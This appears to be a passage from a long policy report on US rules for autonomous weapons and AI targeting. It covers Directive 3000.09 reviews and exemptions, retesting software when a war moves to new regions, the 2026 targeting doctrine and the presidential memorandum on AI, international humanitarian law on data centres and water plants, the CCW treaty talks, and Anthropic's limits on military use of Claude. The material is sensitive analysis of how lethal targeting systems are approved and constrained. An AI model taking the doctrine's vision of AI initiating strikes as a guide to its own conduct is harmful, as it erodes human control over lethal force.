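| 3.c | Later changes to the system | Testers must check that the changes have not degraded critical safety features |
| 3.d | Changes to the design or surroundings | The organisation that owns the weapon must monitor whether more testing is needed |
| 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a | Substantial differences from the approved use | Senior officials must review the weapon again |

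The directive is stricter about changes to a weapon than about changes to its surroundings. New software must go through appropriate tests. If the war moves and the software stays the same, the owner has to monitor the situation, but more tests are required only if someone decides that the new surroundings call for them. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must also verify that this monitoring covers the data the weapon receives and how forces use it.

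The directive sets no minimum number of test cases or maximum false-alarm rate, and it does not require test data from the region of use. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which also leaves room for judgment. It includes decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

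The clause on time and area works best for limits that a weapon can check with a clock and a position fix. A munition that drifts out of its permitted area should stop or ask its operator for input. If it misidentifies a lorry as a launcher with high confidence inside that area, the error would not trigger either response. The clause also mentions other "environmental and operational constraints", which could include snow or heavy civilian traffic, but the weapon or its operator would first have to detect them.

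A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

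The directive does not define "substantially". It is also unclear whether a weapon needs a new review when it moves without any technical change, because these clauses refer to "modified versions" and variants. On a narrow reading, an unaltered munition in a new country is not a modified version and needs no review, while on a broader reading the new intended environment is itself the modification. Commanders' duty to stay within a weapon's testing and approval supports the broader reading, because that duty applies to every use.

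### Exemptions and waivers

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review, though not from its testing rules:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks. They may engage only equipment, and an operator must be able to intervene.
- Autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions.
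- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Patriot battery that protects a base from missiles appears to fit the second group. The Army could therefore take it to another country without a senior review, even though Patriot killed three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense because a crew may have a minute to react. But it leaves the duty to monitor and retest as the most useful protection for friendly aircraft, and that duty depends on the owner to act.

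When there is an urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A war that suddenly reaches a new region could easily create such a need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing section, so the duty to test should still apply after a waiver, but the officials would no longer check the results before the weapon is fielded.

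The law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver and to report each year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public knows much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers have rejected a weapon or demanded more tests.

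### A munition moved from radars to launchers

A hypothetical case shows how the clauses work together. Senior officials have approved an autonomous munition that circles over a desert and attacks air-defence radars. The war then spreads, and a commander in another region wants to use the munition against mobile missile launchers.

| Factor | Approved use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Recognise a radar's signal | Recognise a vehicle in images |
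| Mission | Protect aircraft | Prevent missile launches |
| Environment | Desert with little traffic | Wooded hills and towns |
| Target set | Air-defence radars | Mobile launchers |
| Expected countermeasures | Crews switch radars off | Crews hide launchers among lorries |

All five factors differ, so the old approval does not cover the new use. The munition is not defending a base, and no operator selects each launcher, so no exemption applies. The munition needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, and the modification needs a legal review.

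Testers then have to decide what evidence is enough. If valid targets are rare, even a test on 3,000 local civilian examples with no false alarms may be too small. The directive sets no numerical standard, so reviewers could accept or reject such evidence.

Small changes to the request lead to different results:

- If operators select each launcher and the munition only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Developers would have to remove the autonomous mode, since a weapon designed to work both ways still needs approval.
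- If the commander wants the unaltered munition to attack the same type of radar in the new region, the result depends on whether officials consider the new environment substantially different. A region with many civilian radars would be a strong reason to say yes.
- If the war stays in the desert but the enemy starts using decoy radars, nobody has proposed a new weapon or a new use. Monitoring should reveal that more tests are necessary, but the directive does not order commanders to stop using the munition in the meantime.
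- If the launcher recogniser runs in a separate program that recommends targets to pilots, the directive probably does not apply at all, although its false alarms could lead to the same attacks.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine covers this last case because it sets out how US forces choose targets for any weapon. The Pentagon has updated it at least twice since 2018, in September 2024 and April 2026, but the 2018 edition is still the latest the public can read. Bloomberg reviewed the April 2026 text, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

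A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law. It says clear ethical guidelines are needed but doesn't provide them.

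A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes possible future practice. It would be hard to reconcile with a force that had adopted the chapter's vision.

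None of the passages in Bloomberg's report covers retesting software in a new region. According to one passage on how staff check the software's output, AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate information about a target. That helps if the platforms make different errors, but drones that run the same recognition software could corroborate one another's mistakes, as CENTCOM said two Patriot batteries did in 2003.

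The update also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multi-year process, and it is unclear whether any of them reflect the war in Iran.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary (which it calls the secretary of war) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It also limits what AI suppliers may do, which a later section covers.

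The deadline was 3 September. Three months later, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the new version. It may have done so without an announcement, since it also approved the April targeting doctrine without announcing it. The defense secretary has to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they may learn of a new text before the public does. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which could contain rules that never become public.

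The memorandum gives some idea of what the new version might contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and robust. It defines reliability as working as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

This definition could make the rules on new regions stricter or looser. If the Pentagon requires developers to prove robustness, they will have to test weapons in conditions beyond those they planned for. If officials assume that an approved weapon is robust, they may see less need to review it when the war moves. The measured losses of accuracy in unfamiliar regions are a good reason to require proof.

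The memorandum also ordered that standard methods for testing AI be developed within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials review them before publication "where appropriate", so the Pentagon may already have methods that outsiders have not seen.

### What critics want from the new version

Officials and legislators of both parties agree that the directive needs revising, for different reasons. In Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), Republican senator Joni Ernst said that forces were combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy needed updating, partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran", but did not say what those lessons were. He expects different levels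 of risk and more frequent changes to the policy.

Democratic senator Ruben Gallego fears that haste will weaken human control. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous or AI-enabled systems. According to his office, he also asked whether the Pentagon has assessed the risk that adversaries will provoke accidents to damage America's access to foreign bases. This risk matters when a war spreads, because a force in a new country usually depends on the consent of the host government, which could withdraw it after a single strike on its aircraft or civilians.

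Other critics focus on the framework itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the current version showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies, but called it inadequate to the ethical, legal and security risks. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updated definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Definitions matter for the invented munition because whether an operator chose a class of launchers or one particular group determines whether senior officials must see the proposal at all.

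Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. He still wants Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law. His trust is partly justified, because commanders do not want weapons that hit their own forces, but it depends on somebody measuring reliability in each new place.

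### Who would do the testing

The rules depend heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for testing weapons in realistic conditions. Under the directive, this office sets standards for retesting, directs data collection after the first operational tests, and helps identify when a new environment requires more testing. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The same request would raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, from $225 million to $55 billion, about 240 times as much. If both proposals took effect, the office that sets the standards would have much less money while the number of weapons to test grew substantially.

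The department's staff for responsible AI is also small. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the 14 October findings of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. By February, the division that helps teach staff the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts, or roughly one person for every 100 projects, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

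Three of the ten project officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Such monitoring is the main protection when a war moves and the software does not change. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Ten officials are too few to represent the whole department, and some projects were at an early stage. For decision-support software, the guidelines that encourage continuous monitoring come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction.

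An earlier GAO report suggests that good testing need not slow the delivery of weapons. Its 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies were meant partly to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the defence bill

The Pentagon is building a headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to spread autonomous weapons through the armed forces. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, arguing that war is changing "faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A four-star officer is to lead the command.

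*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly, and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement does not mention testing weapons for new theatres. But the command's head would be a combatant commander, with the same duty as the others to use autonomous weapons only in the ways testers and senior officials have approved.

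Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law. The article adds that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Under the November memo, Hegseth would delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

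The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. This could speed up retesting, because the testers would know the weapons and the theatres. It would also give testing to an organisation whose success depends on fielding weapons quickly, while the independent test office shrinks. If that organisation wants a weapon to pass, a supplier's secret test cases will be of little use.

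Other parts of the draft would strengthen the checks. Liang reports that it would:

- put the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting the directive;
- set criteria for testing and evaluation;
- require a means for operators to supervise a system and stop it, and records of how it selected targets;
- create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

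The database could be especially useful when weapons move to new regions, because testers could count near misses like Patriot's in 1991 by region and notice a weapon's rising error rate before it killed anyone. That works only if units report near misses, including embarrassing ones.

The House committee's version is shorter. It would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the decisions to it. In the summer, Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate language would win final passage, and National Law Review later said it was unclear whether the new command would stay in the final bill.

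### The case for approving weapons faster

The argument for speed is strongest in defence against drones, because an unapproved defence system cannot stop a drone like the one that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

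Hegseth signed the new counter-drone rules on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials should give interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and lawyers should review a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

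A simple comparison shows when delay does more harm than good. Let *s* be the number of lives a system would save each day, *T* the length of the review in days, *p* the chance that the review finds and fixes a serious fault, and *H* the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause. On these terms alone, the review is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > *s* × *T*

In a hypothetical case, a system saves one life every 20 days, so going without it during a 60-day review would mean three more deaths. If the review has a 10% chance of preventing an accident that would kill 20 people, it saves two lives on average, so it does more harm than good. A ten-day review that found the same faults would also save two lives on average, but only half a life would be lost to the delay, so it would be well worth doing. This supports faster reviews, as long as they still find the faults.

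What the rules require depends partly on what counts as a material change. The memo requires officials to use another service's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. But a detector that is reliable at a remote base could give mostly false alarms near a busy airport, where hostile drones are a much smaller share of the traffic. Because the equipment and the threat are the same, an official could conclude that nothing material has changed and use the remote base's results to speed up approval near the airport.

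Interim approval could deal with this if its conditions named the place, the kinds of target and the expiry date. A commander near the airport could then use the system immediately to warn operators, but could let it fire only after a local trial. The memo provides for conditional approvals, but the officials who write them will decide whether to include such limits.

The argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for launchers in another country. According to Lawfare, some people in the Pentagon saw the original directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, and the 2023 version was partly an attempt to clarify it. Breaking Defense found that the revised directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. The directive already exempts most base defences from senior review, so that review applies mainly to weapons that attack. While testers gather evidence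 from the new region, commanders more often have an alternative for these weapons, such as having an operator select each target.

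## International law and the proposed limits on place, time and target

International humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight, binds the Pentagon even if it rewrites or waives its own directive. These rules apply wherever a war spreads, and they cover both attacks that software recommends and attacks that autonomous weapons carry out. They leave most of the judgment to commanders. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, wants states to add fixed limits for autonomous weapons.

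### The rules and whom they bind

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but all states must comply with customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them law. The treaty's core targeting provisions generally reflect custom, according to Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer by legal scholars on targeting in the Iran war.

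| Article | Main requirement | Status for non-parties such as the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Attack only military objectives | Custom, though states disagree about economic targets |
| 57 | Verify targets, minimise civilian harm, and cancel attacks that turn out to be unlawful | Core duties are custom |
| 54 | Do not deprive civilians of objects they need to survive | The ICRC considers the main rule custom; the United States accepts the ban on starving civilians, but its view of the details is less clear |
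| 36 | Review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare | Disputed as custom; the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules |

Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose (meaning its intended future use) or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

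That last phrase means an object's legal status can change, which is the legal side of concept shift. Just Security considers the school in Minab undeniably civilian at the time of the strike, because the Revolutionary Guard had stopped using the building and nothing suggested it would return.

Whether an object is a military objective also depends on where it is. A bridge on the only supply road to a front may qualify because of its location, even though an identical bridge in another country may offer no military advantage. A list of target classes written for one theatre is therefore a poor guide to another, except for objects such as tanks that are military by nature.

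Allies may disagree about whether the same object is a lawful target. The Pentagon's law of war manual counts some industries that sustain a war, such as oil refining, as possible military objectives. Many states and scholars require a closer link to military action than revenue alone. If the United States gave an ally a model trained on the U.S. target list, some of the labels could be wrong under the ally's reading of the law.

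### What an image cannot settle

An image can help with each part of the legal test, but it seldom answers the whole question.

| Legal question | What an image may show | What staff still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object military by nature? | A tank or a radar | Whether it is a decoy or a wreck |
| Does its location matter? | A bridge or a hilltop | Both sides' plans and supply routes |
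| Does an army use it? | Soldiers at the entrance | What happens inside, and whether it continues |
| Will an army use it? | Building work | What the army intends |
| Would an attack offer a definite advantage? | The object's size and position | What the enemy would lose, and how soon it could replace it |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Nearby houses | Who is inside, which services depend on the site, and how much the attack would achieve |

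Judgments about people are harder still. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. One condition is that the person's act must be connected to the conflict, and Vestner (2024) notes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that this depends heavily on perceived intent. Wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting are also protected, but deciding whether a wound is serious enough has traditionally relied on common sense and good faith.

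States also disagree about which members of organised armed groups are lawful targets. Some include every member, as the IDF does, while others include only those with a continuous combat function. Police officers are generally civilians unless a state has made them part of its armed forces. A model cannot learn the answers to these questions from images, because people have to choose a legal position before they can label the training data.

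Vestner expects AI to change how armed forces apply the law. The present standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith. Because programmers need precise criteria, that standard is likely to give way to levels of statistical certainty set in advance. He mentions the opposing view, held by Human Rights Watch and others, that the rules cannot be reduced to numbers.

A numerical standard would require a state to reveal how much doubt it accepts. But the standard would be reliable only if the state recalculated the certainty of its target identifications for each region, since an object flagged by the system is less likely to be a valid target where valid targets are rarer. A force that set its threshold in one region and kept it in another could appear to meet its written standard while mostly attacking the wrong objects.

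Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available indicates otherwise, but the manual doesn't set a percentage for how certain they must be. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the certainty a commander needs depends on the value of the attack, its chance of success and the harm that a mistake would cause.

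### A data centre that serves civilians and an army

The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 raised the question of when a data centre is a military objective. The particular building has to serve military action now, or the attacker has to have good grounds to expect that it will. The owner's contracts with an army are not enough. Just Security would count a centre as a military objective if it stores military intelligence or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files on park rangers who work for the US Army. It would also exclude a centre where developers once trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere.

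There is no public evidence that any army used the centres Iran hit. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on its own premises. A more plausible military use is running AI close to the fighting to reduce delays. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security says only that the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no military use.

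Iranian state television said the attack was meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish a target's role before attacking it.

If an army used 5% of a building's servers for current operations, the whole building could be a military objective under the dominant view, as legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). The attacker would still have to consider proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

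States disagree about what to count as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so damage to the other 95% of the servers would not count. The ICRC would count damage to any servers the attacker could identify as purely civilian. It would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers, if one were feasible. Under both views, the attacker must count deaths and injuries outside the building, including those caused by the loss of services.

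If the army keeps copies of the same data in three centres, destroying one brings little military advantage, so a smaller amount of civilian harm would be excessive. Targeting software would need information on where the copies are, which a satellite image of the building cannot show. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the legal question of whether data can itself be a military objective, which even a complete record of the servers would not settle.

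The defender also has responsibilities. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that an army's decision to run military systems on a cloud it shares with civilians could raise legal concerns, particularly if it makes a strike more likely.

### A desalination plant

Water plants have stronger protection. Article 54 covers objects indispensable to the survival of civilians, such as drinking water installations. About 100 million people in the Gulf region rely on desalinated water, according to the Geneva Water Hub, so most desalination plants there fit that description.

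Opinio Juris' *Water Under Fire* (2026) sets out the exceptions. A plant loses the special protection if it supplies water only to armed forces. It can also lose that protection if an army uses it in direct support of military action, for instance as a firing position, but even then an attack is prohibited if it is expected to starve civilians or force them to move. A state may destroy such objects on territory it controls when it is defending itself against an invasion.

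Military use affects a desalination plant's protection differently from a data centre's. A plant that supplies both a city and an army base keeps its special protection because it does not supply armed forces alone. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, said in Small Wars Journal's *Trump's threat against Iran desalination plants would be a war crime* (2026) that ordering a strike on a plant would be "manifestly unlawful" unless the plant supplied only a military base.

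The article prohibits attacks made for the specific purpose of denying civilians water, which leaves room for argument when a water plant shares a site with a power station. An attacker could say its purpose was to cut electricity to a radar. The attacker would still have to show that the power station was a military objective, and the loss of water would count as civilian harm.

An enemy's attack on one plant does not justify an attack on another. Reprisals are unlawful acts that a state commits to make an enemy stop its own violations. Additional Protocol I prohibits reprisals against objects that civilians need to survive. It is disputed whether that ban binds states that have not joined the protocol, but customary law allows reprisals only as a last resort, after a high-level decision and a public announcement, and only until the violations stop. Just Security doubts that the parties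 to the Iran war met these conditions.

The important facts for targeting software are where a desalination plant's pipes lead and whether people have another source of water. A model can learn to recognise the plant's tanks and intake pipes in an image, which would be useful for a no-strike list, but it could not establish from the same image that the plant served only a military base.

### Verifying a target and cancelling an attack

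Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. Because the duty depends on what is feasible, a mistaken attack does not always violate it. A Patriot crew with one minute to react can check far less than planners who have had a building on their list for years. The evidence available before the strike on Minab, such as old and new images and the school's website, therefore matters to the UN mission's finding of recklessness.

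Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that a force may have to meet a higher standard when technology makes additional precautions feasible. A commander who has a tool that can compare every target record with recent images, for example, will find it harder to defend not using it. Fewer precautions may be feasible at first in a new country with few records. But commanders usually know that nobody has tested their software there, and they can wait for other evidence when a target isn't urgent.

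Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user's legal assessment can become out of date after an autonomous weapon is activated. If the weapon sends no information back, its user may never learn that the facts have changed. A communication link and a way to stop the weapon therefore help a force to meet its legal duty.

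### Whether a change calls for a new weapons review

Under Article 36, a state must determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Autonomous weapons clearly need this review. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision-support systems do. The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, and that software that influences how forces use weapons is a method. On that view, programs such as Maven and Lavender also need a review, but states have not addressed the question systematically.

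The article doesn't define when a system that has already passed becomes "new" again. The arguments differ with the kind of change:

- A software update changes the system itself, and retraining can alter its errors on every kind of target. The case for another review is therefore strong. But if developers update a model every few days, lawyers cannot start from the beginning each time, so they would have to decide in advance which changes matter and which tests can run automatically.
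- A new target class leaves the weapon's hardware and perhaps most of its software as they were, so a state could say that the weapon isn't new. Against this, evidence that a munition can tell radars from civilian objects says little about whether it can tell missile launchers from lorries. Using it against launchers could also count as a new method.
- A new region is the hardest case. An army does not review its rifles again when it crosses a border, and commanders have to apply Article 57 to each attack anyway. But a rifle works in much the same way in both countries, while an image recogniser's error rate may change greatly.

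The broader reading fits the technical evidence better for systems that rely on recognition. If reviewers used tests in one region to conclude that a weapon could distinguish targets from civilians, their conclusion has no support elsewhere. Reviewers could avoid much of the dispute by writing the operating envelope into the approval, so that any use outside it would need more evidence and another decision.

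Even a broad reading of Article 36 would have limited effect unless states disclosed their reviews. The article does not require this, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a review took place or which conditions it covered.

### Testing language models as forces use them

Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey extend the argument about testing to large language models that help select and rank targets. They want states to prove, before deployment, that such systems can be used lawfully under real operating conditions. The test should cover the model together with its data and interface, the people who use it, the chain of command and the speed of the work.

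Shoker and Dorsey point out that AI companies mostly set their own safety tests, and that these tests do not cover targeting law or military decision support. The usual benchmarks are also static, so they don't measure how tired officers under pressure respond to a confident but wrong answer.

A test of the model alone would not measure how many of its errors officers catch. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 are wrong. Officers with ten minutes per case catch 90 of the errors, but with 20 seconds per case they catch only 20. The number of errors that get through rises from ten to 80, eight times as many, although the model is 90% accurate in both cases. Officers could also catch fewer errors after moving to a country they do not know, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

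The Pentagon has claimed one success in using AI to protect civilians. In an Army exercise, an assistant called AskSage reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not show the checks were accurate. The Pentagon centre that worked on these tools shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025.

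They also contrast official claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. The count is evidence of great harm, but we cannot tell from it whether the same campaign would have killed more or fewer people without AI.

Requiring proof before deployment is difficult in practice because no exercise fully reproduces a war. Shoker and Dorsey do not say how large a test must be or what error rate would pass. Their proposal is still workable as a minimum. Testers could insert known errors into a realistic exercise, run it at wartime speed with the officers who will use the system, and count how many errors reach the commander.

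### The Red Cross committee's limits

In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also confine them to situations without civilians or civilian objects and require human supervision with the ability to intervene.

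Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. These limits respond to that concern, and each reduces a different part of the uncertainty.

| Limit | How it helps with distribution shift | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target, such as objects that are military by nature | Their correct label seldom depends on who is using them, so concept shift is less likely | Decoys, wrecks and civilian objects that look similar |
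| Duration | Less can change between the last human check and the attack | A sudden change soon after activation |
| Area | Images and traffic stay closer to those in local tests, which limits covariate and label shift | New camouflage or traffic inside the area |
| Scale, such as the number of attacks | The error rate stays the same, but fewer errors occur before people check the results | One error may kill many people |

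A time limit can have a large effect. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an initially empty target area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), which is about 8% for a weapon that searches for ten minutes and about 95% for one that searches for six hours. The user's assessment that no civilians were present would almost certainly be out of date by the end of the longer search.

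A limit on scale restricts how many attacks a weapon can make before somebody reviews the results. If half of the weapon's flags are wrong in a new region, a limit of four attacks means two mistakes on average before the review. Without a limit, 100 attacks would mean about 50.

Whether the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons applies to a weapon depends on where it is used, although the ban is usually described as covering a kind of weapon. A munition that tested well in one desert may be unpredictable in a city where it has never been tested. To enforce the ban, states would have to decide how much local evidence makes a weapon predictable enough, and the proposal gives no number.

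The proposed ban on attacking people follows from the difficulty of judging their status. It would also stop a state from widening the class of people an autonomous weapon is set to attack. Vestner thinks states may instead define patterns of behaviour that count as direct participation in hostilities. States have already chosen some drone targets this way, without knowing who the people were. Such patterns could be especially unreliable in a new region, because men who carry rifles at night may be fighters in one district and farmers guarding livestock in another.

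None of these limits would have covered Lavender or Maven as long as people approved the strikes. Blanchard and Bruun consider adding decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons or addressing them in a separate process. Participants in the existing talks have a decade of expertise but have avoided rules that single out AI. A separate process could deal with AI directly, but it would take time and might produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons.

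### The treaty talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The experts did not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding.

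Early in 2026, Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported complaints that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. The loss of the reliability language matters when a war moves, because a duty to keep a weapon reliable would give states a reason to test it again in each new region.

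Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

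The convention's review conference rejected that step. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over two years and to make recommendations on its legal status. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

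About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The 163 votes in October do not contradict this count, because they were for an instrument of some kind and countries outside the convention could also vote.

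The United States and Russia have long argued in these talks that existing law is sufficient. That law already prohibits attacks on civilians and requires precautions, whatever the weapon. Fixed limits could also rule out a lawful use, such as a long search of an empty sea for warships. Limits on time and area are often software settings, which other states would find hard to verify.

Existing law leaves each commander to decide how much evidence is enough, often in secret and under pressure. A treaty limit on area or target type would force that decision earlier, when there is time to test. Commanders could also follow such a limit in a new region before they know the software's error rate there.

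Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. The new mandate runs until 2028, and the consensus rule will still apply when it ends.

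## Withholding AI from some missions

A government, a commander or a supplier can keep AI out of a mission without waiting for the new round of treaty talks, which runs until 2028. Anthropic tried to do this as a supplier in early 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk.

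### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use for these agencies allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two exclusions.

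In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to mass surveillance mainly because the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

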